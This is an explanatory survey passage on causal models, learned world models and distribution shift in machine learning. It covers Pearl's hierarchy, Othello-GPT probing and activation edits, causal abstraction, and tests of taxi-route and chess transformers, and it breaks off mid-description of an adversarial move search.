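# Causal representations and world models in machine learning, and whether they support out-of-distribution generalisation

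## What are causal models, world models and distribution shifts?

A causal model describes mathematically how the quantities in a system affect one another. Unlike an ordinary statistical model, which describes only which quantities go together, it also gives the result of changing one of them. In machine learning, a world model is a learned model of an environment, such as a game board, a road or a kitchen, that a program can use to keep track of what is there or predict what will happen next. Both ideas are decades old, and they are now part of a debate about whether a neural network trained only to predict learns about the process behind its data, and whether such knowledge helps when the data change.

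Good results on one set of data are evidence that a model will do well only on more data of the same kind. The data can change when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or a robot enters a kitchen where the furniture is arranged differently. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Many researchers expect causal knowledge to help, because the way causes produce their effects often stays the same when surface patterns change. They call an internal encoding a causal representation if its variables match the causes behind the data.

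### Structural causal models and interventions

Causal modelling goes back to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The form that matters most here is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: the variables in the model, some background variables whose values come from outside it, one function for each variable in the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function has the form

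v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its causal parents), and u_i for the background influences on it (its noise term). The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. Each such equation is called a mechanism. The term is also commonly used for the conditional distribution P(v_i | pa_i), which we get from the equation by averaging over the noise.

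The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. It shows which variables depend on which, but only the equations show how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if the igniter is pressed, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

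Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 by other means, say with kerosene and a match. This is an intervention. To compute its effect, we replace the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leave every other equation unchanged. The meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changes pass only from causes to effects. Setting a variable X to the value x in this way is written do(X = x).

In terms of probabilities, if the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor per mechanism:

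P(v_1, …, v_n) = P(v_1 | pa_1) × … × P(v_n | pa_n)

An intervention on one variable removes that variable's factor from the product, fixes the variable's value, and leaves the other factors unchanged. So a single model gives the distribution under every possible intervention.

### Pearl's three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Questions of association are about what we observe, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Questions of intervention are about the effects of an action, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but a model that can answer those two cannot always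 answer counterfactual ones. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives the example of a shop that wants to double a price. The shop cannot predict what will happen from past sales alone, because customers will react to the new price.

A small model illustrates all three levels. Let X be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Let N be a noise term that equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Let Y = X xor N, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and N is 1. Y therefore copies X, with an error one time in ten.

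We can use *association* to predict either variable from the other. Someone who sees X = 0 should give Y = 1 a probability of 0.1, and someone who sees Y = 1 should give X = 1 a probability of 0.9.

*Intervention.* Under do(X = 0), Y = 1 has probability 0.1, the same as before, because nothing influences both X and Y. Under do(Y = 1), X = 1 has probability 0.5 rather than 0.9, because setting Y does not affect X, which is still a fair coin.

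Suppose we observed X = 1 and Y = 1. A counterfactual question is what Y would have been had X been 0. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives three steps for answering such questions: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the noise from what happened. Here Y equals X, so N = 0. Action means changing the variable, in this case by setting X to 0. Prediction means running the equations forward with the inferred noise, which gives Y = 0 xor 0 = 0. Y would therefore certainly have been 0, whereas the intervention do(X = 0) on a fresh case leaves a 10% chance that Y = 1, because the noise in that case is unknown.

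This last step needs the equations themselves, and no experiment can replace them. For example, Y could instead depend on a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When X = 0, Y is 1 if the number is below 0.1; when X = 1, Y is 1 if it is below 0.9. Observations and experiments on X and Y would give exactly the same frequencies as in the xor model. But after seeing X = 1 and Y = 1, we could infer only that the number was below 0.9, so the probability that Y would still have been 1 had X been 0 is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. In the xor model that probability is zero. Pearl makes the same point with a game of guessing a fair coin toss. Experiments show that guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, but a player who has just won can conclude that the other guess would have lost.

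In the coin example, seeing X and setting X happened to give the same result. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example where they give opposite results. In an imaginary population, a quarter of the patients have natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills everyone else who takes it. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population.

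| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients observed in each group | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone had to follow the rule | 25% | 40% |

The records make the drug look as if it saves lives, but giving it to everyone would cause many deaths. The counterfactual results show that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. This suggests the doctors were choosing well whom to treat. All these results follow from one set of equations, but someone with only the hospital records could not derive them all.

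### Three meanings of "world model"

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, working on control theory, proved that some optimal regulator of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. Their theorem is often summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that this overstates the result, because the function could be trivial. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, have used models for planning. Sometimes the designers supplied the model, as with the rules of chess, but in *World Models* (2018) David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had the system learn it.

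By 2026, researchers were using the term "world model" broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictors of how a system evolves, video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce future observations and actions together. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, add the implicit knowledge inside a large generative model, and complain that one label now covers quite different commitments. They are right, and three meanings in particular need to be distinguished.

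One meaning of "world model" is a *representation of the current state*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this meaning in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and drives the motors. By their definition, the network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its internal activity into the robot's position on a floor plan. The network doesn't have to predict the effects of its movements.

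"World model" can also mean a *predictor of the next state*, given the current state and an action. It estimates p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), where s is the state, a the action and t the time. An agent can use it to simulate actions before taking one. Zhu separates it from a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its action. Both are conditional predictions, but a policy predicts the action from the situation, while a next-state predictor predicts the outcome from the action. A world model in this sense need not contain a world model in Li and colleagues' sense. A network may predict the next video frame well even though nobody can find a readable representation of the scene's layout inside it.

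The most demanding meaning is a *causal model* that can answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels. A next-state predictor takes an action as input, but whether it predicts the effect of an intervention depends on its training data. According to Kori and Russo, it does if the data cover the actions in question and either the training actions were random or nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose a model learns from silent video of human drivers, who brake when they hear a siren. In the recordings, braking often comes just before an ambulance drives into view. The model may predict those recordings very well and still wrongly predict that making a car brake makes an ambulance more likely to appear.

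Richens and Everitt use "causal world models" to mean causal Bayesian networks, which consist of a causal graph and the conditional distribution of each variable given its parents. Such a network can be used to answer questions about association and intervention, but not counterfactuals, because it leaves out the equations and the noise.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution of the data from one domain to another. A domain is a setting from which data come, such as a hospital, a year or a simulator configuration. An ordinary prediction task has inputs X and a label Y, whose joint distribution can be written as P(X) P(Y | X) or as P(Y) P(X | Y). The common names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

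A model can generalise to a new domain only if something stays the same between that domain and the training data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which the probabilities of the two answers swap in the new domain. Only the distribution has changed, but a model that did well before now does badly. No method can handle every shift, so anyone who claims that a method generalises has to say which shifts the claim covers.

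| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays | In the coin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of the inputs | The label given the inputs | X = 1 with probability 0.8; the task is to predict Y from X |
| Label shift | The distribution of the labels | The inputs given the label | X = 1 with probability 0.8; the task is to predict X from Y |
| Concept shift | The label given the inputs | The distribution of the inputs | N = 1 with probability 0.3; the task is to predict Y from X |
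| Selection | Which cases enter the data | The process that produces the cases | Cases with X = 0 and Y = 0 go unrecorded |

The same event, here bending a coin, can cause both covariate shift and label shift. Predicting Y from X requires no relearning, because P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is still 0.9, but predicting X from Y, the cause from the effect, does, because P(X = 1 | Y = 1) has risen from 0.90 to about 0.97. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, accordingly treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the inputs cause the label. Its example is a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons.

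Label shift often comes from the way people gather data. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that when people sample data by label, they may set the class proportions by design. For example, a medical training set may be half sick and half healthy patients, while the disease is rare in the clinic. P(X | Y) can also change, for instance when new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different.

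Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. If N = 1 in 30% of cases, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and data on X alone cannot reveal the change. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the most difficult shift because techniques such as reweighting the training data can partly correct for the others but offer no guarantees when P(Y | X) changes.

Selection is harder to recognise, because it can look like a concept shift even when no mechanism has changed. If cases with X = 0 and Y = 0 are left out of the dataset, then Y = 1 in every recorded case with X = 0, although the true rate is one in ten. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a more realistic example, a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure but is trained only on people who complained of chest pain. It measures a shift in bits, as the divergence between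 the selected distribution and the full one, and splits it into a covariate part and a concept part. In the coin example, the shift is 0.86 bits, with 0.56 from the change in X and 0.30 from the apparent change in how Y depends on X.

The data alone often cannot show why a distribution changed. A change in P(Y | X) may come from a new mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause, or selection, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) stresses that each calls for a different remedy. Data from several domains can help. Suppose the selection rule depends on a hidden effect of the recorded variables. If that effect's mechanism changes, all the variables upstream of it appear to shift at once. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses this pattern to distinguish selection from hidden common causes.

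We can write most of these shifts as interventions only if we allow a looser kind than do(X = x). A *soft* intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another mechanism rather than with a constant. Bending the coin is a soft intervention on X, and making the copy less reliable is one on Y. Moving an object in an image and adding noise to a sensor are soft interventions too. The intervention can also be far upstream of the change we observe. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes activity figures that change only because more young users have joined, while people of any given age behave as before. The intervention is on age, and its effect reaches the activity figures through unchanged mechanisms.

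Richens and Everitt name two changes that do not fit naturally as interventions: selection, and a change in the set of variables, as when the new domain contains something the old one lacked. If interventions can be mixed freely, they can reproduce any distribution over a fixed set of variables, including a selected one, by forcing all the variables to the right values in the right proportions. But this overwrites every mechanism in the model, so nothing remains to carry over from one domain to the next. Selection is harmless when it acts on a variable that has no causes in the model, such as X in the coin example, because it gives the same distribution as a soft intervention on that variable.

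Two questions remain. The first is whether trained networks contain world models in any of the three senses. The second is whether having a world model, or building causal structure in by hand, makes a system more accurate when the distribution shifts. Answering one does not settle the other, because a network could encode the state of a board perfectly and still fail on an unfamiliar position, and a predictor with no causal structure might still be accurate if the shifts are mild.

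## How can one tell whether a network contains a world model?

One way to test for a world model is to look inside the network for an encoding of the world, change that encoding, and see whether the output changes to match. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The game suits this test because its "world" is only a board, whose exact state we know after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello-GPT to test whether a network trained on sequences merely memorises surface statistics or also represents the process that produces the sequences.

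### Training on moves alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it is not enough to know its current colour.

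Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares. The network received the 60 playable squares as 60 unrelated words, with no information about which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board. Its only task was to predict the next move.

Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. Memorisation cannot explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that opens at C5, a quarter of the game tree. But good predictions alone don't show how the network makes them.

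### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Here the probe receives the 512 numbers that one layer computes at the latest move, and classifies each square as black, white or empty. Li and colleagues tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, and nonlinear probes with one hidden layer. They ran the same probes on an untrained network as a control. The table gives the error rates at the best layer in each case. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%.

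| | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network matters as a control because the moves determine the board. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from any network that merely passed the moves along, in which case the probe, rather than the network, would have learned Othello. The nonlinear probe does badly on the untrained network, so it can't be computing the board entirely by itself. The control isn't conclusive, though, because training may simply have rearranged the moves into a form from which the board is easier to compute.

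*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed much of this doubt by labelling the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

These labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both sides, and they make the rule for a legal move the same for both. They also explain why linear probes did so badly on colours. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is a version of the xor function from the coin example, which no weighted sum of "mine" and "Black's turn" can compute.

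Still, how much of that 99% could we get without working out which discs flip? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training predictors on which player placed each disc, without ever simulating a flip. They reached 81% accuracy on the "mine" and "yours" labels. Garg treats this as a floor and calculates how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

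The ceiling here is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between its floor and this ceiling, which is good evidence that the network computes which discs have been flipped. The linear probe for black and white scores 74%, below its floor of 80%, so it provides no such evidence.

Claims about world models in language models have weaker support on this scale. Earlier researchers reported that the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, encode the coordinates of named places. Garg found that short letter sequences in the names already explain 61% of the variation in location worldwide, although the published probes explain 63–77% of the variation that remains. For places in New York City, the results give no evidence of a city map, since the names alone explain 33% of the variation, while the published probes explain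 22% with the smaller model and 36% with the larger one.

The Othello result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the board layout and that the models' board features closely resemble one another.

### Editing the board

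A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper on defining world models points out that even linear maps are fairly powerful when a layer has many activations. Some weighted sum of those activations may happen to track an aspect of the world that the later layers don't use. Researchers check for this with an activation intervention, in which they change the network's internal activations and observe how its output changes.

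In the Othello experiment, the aim was to change a single square, for example to turn the white disc at E6 black. The researchers kept the nonlinear probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for E6 was "black":

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activations, p(x) is the board the probe reads from them, B′ is the edited board, L is the mismatch between the two boards, and α is the step size. The network then continued from the edited activations. The next layer tended to restore the old disc because it still received information from the unedited earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer.

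Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. They counted each illegal move in the network's list and each legal move missing from it as an error. They tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to boards no legal game can produce.

| Edited board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
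| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The unreachable boards are the harder test. An edit towards a reachable board might work only because it makes the activations resemble those from another ordinary game. No game leads to an unreachable board, so if the network's predictions are correct after an edit towards one, the later layers are probably computing legal moves from the encoded board.

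The edit is relevant to "what if" questions because it works like the intervention do(E6 = black), overriding the history that made E6 white while leaving the rules for legal moves unchanged. Once we know the moves, nothing in Othello is random, so the result is also a counterfactual about which moves would have been legal in that particular game had E6 been black.

The experiment has two limits. Each edit changed only one square, so even an impossible board consisted mostly of familiar lines of discs. The researchers also introduced the alternative boards themselves by editing the activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the network ever represents alternatives to the actual board on its own.

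Tests on large language models have been much less precise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but predicting that the model will talk about the bridge is far vaguer than predicting an exact list of legal moves.

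### Swapping activations between inputs

Editing one variable shows that the variable matters, but not that the network as a whole follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction tests that larger claim by treating the algorithm and the network as causal models, with the network having many more variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions have matching effects.

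*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task on two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, does the same with B₂ for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

Consider a simplified version of their network. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and it has four hidden units:

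h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

It answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. We might guess that h₁ and h₂ together encode B₁, with two zeros meaning "the first pair matches". An interchange intervention tests the guess:

1. Run the network on the input 0, 0, 1, 0 and record h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.
2. Run it on the input 1, 0, 1, 1. Now h₁ = 1 and the other units are 0, so the answer is "no".
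3. Run it on 1, 0, 1, 1 again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. All four units are now 0, so the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. On 1, 0, 1, 1 it has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. Replacing B₁ with its value from the other input, which is 1, changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

The answers match, as they should if the guess is right. If we had guessed that h₂ alone encodes B₁, the swap would have changed nothing, because h₂ is 0 for both inputs. The network would still have answered "no" while the algorithm answered "yes". Researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and report how often the answers agree, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. The swapped values come from real runs of the network, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT could produce activations that no real game produces.

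Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the pairs task, they could not match any groups of neurons to B₁ and B₂. They found a match only after rotating a layer's activation space, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons. Researchers therefore usually apply an invertible map to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map the result back. They train the map to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

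### How flexible can the map be?

The test becomes uninformative if the map is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem requires fairly mild conditions: the possible inputs are countable, each layer keeps all the information about the input, each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and the network is big enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

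The theorem is plausible because a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from a layer that retains all of it, then calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. Since every output is reachable from that layer, the map can also send each swap to an activation that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that we meant to attribute to the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences that introduce two people and break off after something like "Bob gave it to", where the next word should be the other person's name. The candidate algorithm tracks which of the two is giving. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The same kind of map also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that had never learned the task.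 Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own performance.

Using only linear maps would miss anything a network encodes in another form. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a vector's direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's length, which no linear map can separate. Linear maps can also find false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports cases where they link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on the harder tasks, and more expressive linear maps made false matches more likely.

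A better response is to test the map on different data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it works on new ones. Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. But their maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set is not enough.

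Geiger and colleagues also use generalisation and prediction to decide which maps to allow. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two shapes match, except for one mismatched pair that it treats as matching. An algorithm with this exception built in would describe the network perfectly, but then nothing would count as a mistake. It may be more useful to attribute the simpler algorithm, without the exception, to the network and say that the network misrepresents that pair.

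This objection applies less to the Othello edits than to the studies that Sutter and colleagues criticise. In those studies, training adjusts the map to make the network produce the right outputs. The Othello probe learned only to identify boards, and its training never used the network's predicted moves. That training therefore can't explain why an edit based on the probe produces the right legal moves when it does.

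### Conditions for a learned world model

To rule out trivial cases, Li and colleagues (2025) add several conditions to the definition from the robot vacuum cleaner example. The table applies these conditions to the Othello-GPT trained on random games.

| Condition | What it requires | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a world model | A simple function reads the state of the world from the activations | A linear probe reads "mine", "yours" and "empty" with over 99% accuracy |
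| Learned | No comparably simple function reads the state from the input | Knowing who placed each disc gives only 81% accuracy |
| Emergent | No comparably simple function reads the state from the output | Different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | The encoded state predicts some varying aspect of the output | Editing a square reduces errors from 2.68 to 0.12 |
| Causally complete | The encoded state determines the whole output | Not established |

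The "learned" condition is easy to fail. Simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding a map inside a language model does not show that the network learned one. The "emergent" condition excludes, for example, a network trained to rate the sentiment of a text, because we would expect to find sentiment represented inside it.

A representation inside a network can also affect the output without fully determining it. In 2017, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the neuron at different values, although sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

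Finally, a world model may be *local*, working only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that we can hope to find only local world models in general-purpose systems. That seems reasonable, and it means that we can infer little about other domains from a successful test in one.

Othello-GPT encodes the whole board, even though some discs make no difference to the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this to pre-caching, in which a network computes something at one step because later predictions will depend on it, and circuit sharing, in which it uses the same internal machinery for several purposes. The training signal from the immediate next move mainly favours distinguishing boards that have different legal moves.

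A system can make perfect predictions without containing a world model, as Li and colleagues define the term. A lookup table could play perfect noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but they do not think it helpful to say that it models the game.

### One board update or many local rules?

Othello-GPT must update its encoded board after each move. A programmer would write one general routine that checks outwards from the new disc in eight directions and flips the trapped discs. In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the network instead uses many separate rules, each for a particular part of the board.

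*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the post's examples. A neuron in an early layer fires when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is usually a sensible guess, but it can be wrong because the rule does not check the colours of B4 and C4. An accurate board has to come from many such neurons acting together. Other neurons, in the middle layers, respond to patterns of discs that make one particular move legal.

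Singh and colleagues looked for these rules automatically. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when such neurons were replaced with their trees, but fell sharply when the neurons were deleted.

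A finer test gave weaker results. For each square, the researchers deleted the neurons that seemed to detect one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared target positions, where that pattern made the move legal, with control positions, where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the target positions and 1.5% of the controls. Without the squares near the centre, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The neurons clearly have specific effects, but the move kept at least 1% of its probability in more than nine out of ten target positions, so other parts of the network must contribute too. Singh and colleagues cite work that found disc-flipping circuits that do not follow simple rules.

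These local rules are compatible with a representation of the current state, because many of them take the encoded board as their input. They do suggest that the network lacks a single compact version of the game's dynamics, but "bag of heuristics" may make the network sound worse than it is. As the original Othello paper notes, a move is legal if a line of discs in *any* of eight directions meets the condition. A transformer that checks all the squares and directions in parallel could easily end up with a separate detector for each pattern, even if its detectors covered the game perfectly. The network is therefore better judged by whether its detectors leave any cases uncovered.

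Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that we should expect gaps, because networks often capture real regularities but spread their competence over fragments that are reliable only locally. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that general mechanisms in language models coexist with shallow heuristics. If so, evidence of a world model in one place doesn't guarantee that the network uses it everywhere.

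Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, distinguishing moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves legal only for the other player. This total stays low for most of the game but rises towards the end, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.01%, which is compatible with this result because they counted only the network's most probable move, over all stages of the game.

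Linear probes on the activations after an illegal move can also detect that the move was illegal and which rule it broke. Even a crude score based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next is higher for a randomly chosen illegal move than for a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time. But Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether the network uses this information, so here too the information may be readable but unused.

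## Do learned world models hold up outside familiar sequences?

The Othello experiments mostly tested networks on games like the ones in their training data. To tell whether a network has learned the rules of a world or only the patterns common in its training data, researchers need sequences that follow the same rules but look different, such as a taxi route with a detour or a chess game full of senseless moves. They also need a better measure than how often the network's next step is legal, which is the usual one.

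### Why next-step accuracy misleads

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns almost never fill up before the end of the game. The program is therefore nearly perfect by the usual measure, the share of moves that are legal, even though it contains no information about the board.

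The researchers prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if its next steps are right after every possible sequence. But a model that is almost always right can still be far from recovering them, because two positions can allow the same moves for a long time before they differ. Suppose two positions on a six-row Connect Four board are identical except that the first column holds two discs in one and three in the other. All seven columns are open in both. The shortest sequence that separates them is four more discs in the first column, which fit in one position and overflow in the other. A test of only the next move can't detect that a model confuses the two.

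Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their tests apply to any world with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them (a deterministic finite automaton). They count a continuation as accepted if the model assigns each step a probability above 1%.

- *Sequence compression* uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner with the same destination ahead. The model should accept exactly the same continuations after both.
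- *Sequence distinction* uses two sequences that lead to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's own predictions that are real.

### A taxi driver without a map

In the main experiment, the researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

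| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location found by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

All three networks scored well enough in the first two columns of results to suggest that they had learned the map, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the random-walk network's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

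The researchers then simulated detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let the network continue. The table shows how often the whole route stayed legal.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
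| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk network fails the compression test half the time, yet it handles a detour at every other turn. This may be partly because the test is so strict that a pair of routes fails if a single continuation scores just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after the other. The network's nearly perfect distinction scores match its robustness much better.

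The two Othello networks from the previous section got different results on the same tests. The one trained on random games did well on both and played almost perfectly despite detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is probably because experts rarely make legal but foolish moves, so their games contain few examples that would help a network distinguish illegal moves from unwise ones.

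Training methods matter too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the taxi data when a network is trained to predict several steps at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses 48 layers for the task instead of 12, on the grounds that depth helps transformers track a changing state.

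### Provoking illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for the sequences most likely to cause a mistake instead of testing random detours. They call a model *sound* if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves the game unfinished. A model can be sound even if there are legal moves it would never play. Learning the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone is impossible in general, but soundness is possible in theory, and one counterexample proves that a model isn't sound.

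Researchers trained 24 chess transformers, each with 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three were one each of games by strong players, the chess engine Stockfish, and ordinary users of the website Lichess. The networks received only the list of moves, without being shown the board.

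In the strongest attack, a program plays White against the network. After the moves s so far, it chooses

a* = the legal move a that maximises max over illegal b of M(b | s, a)

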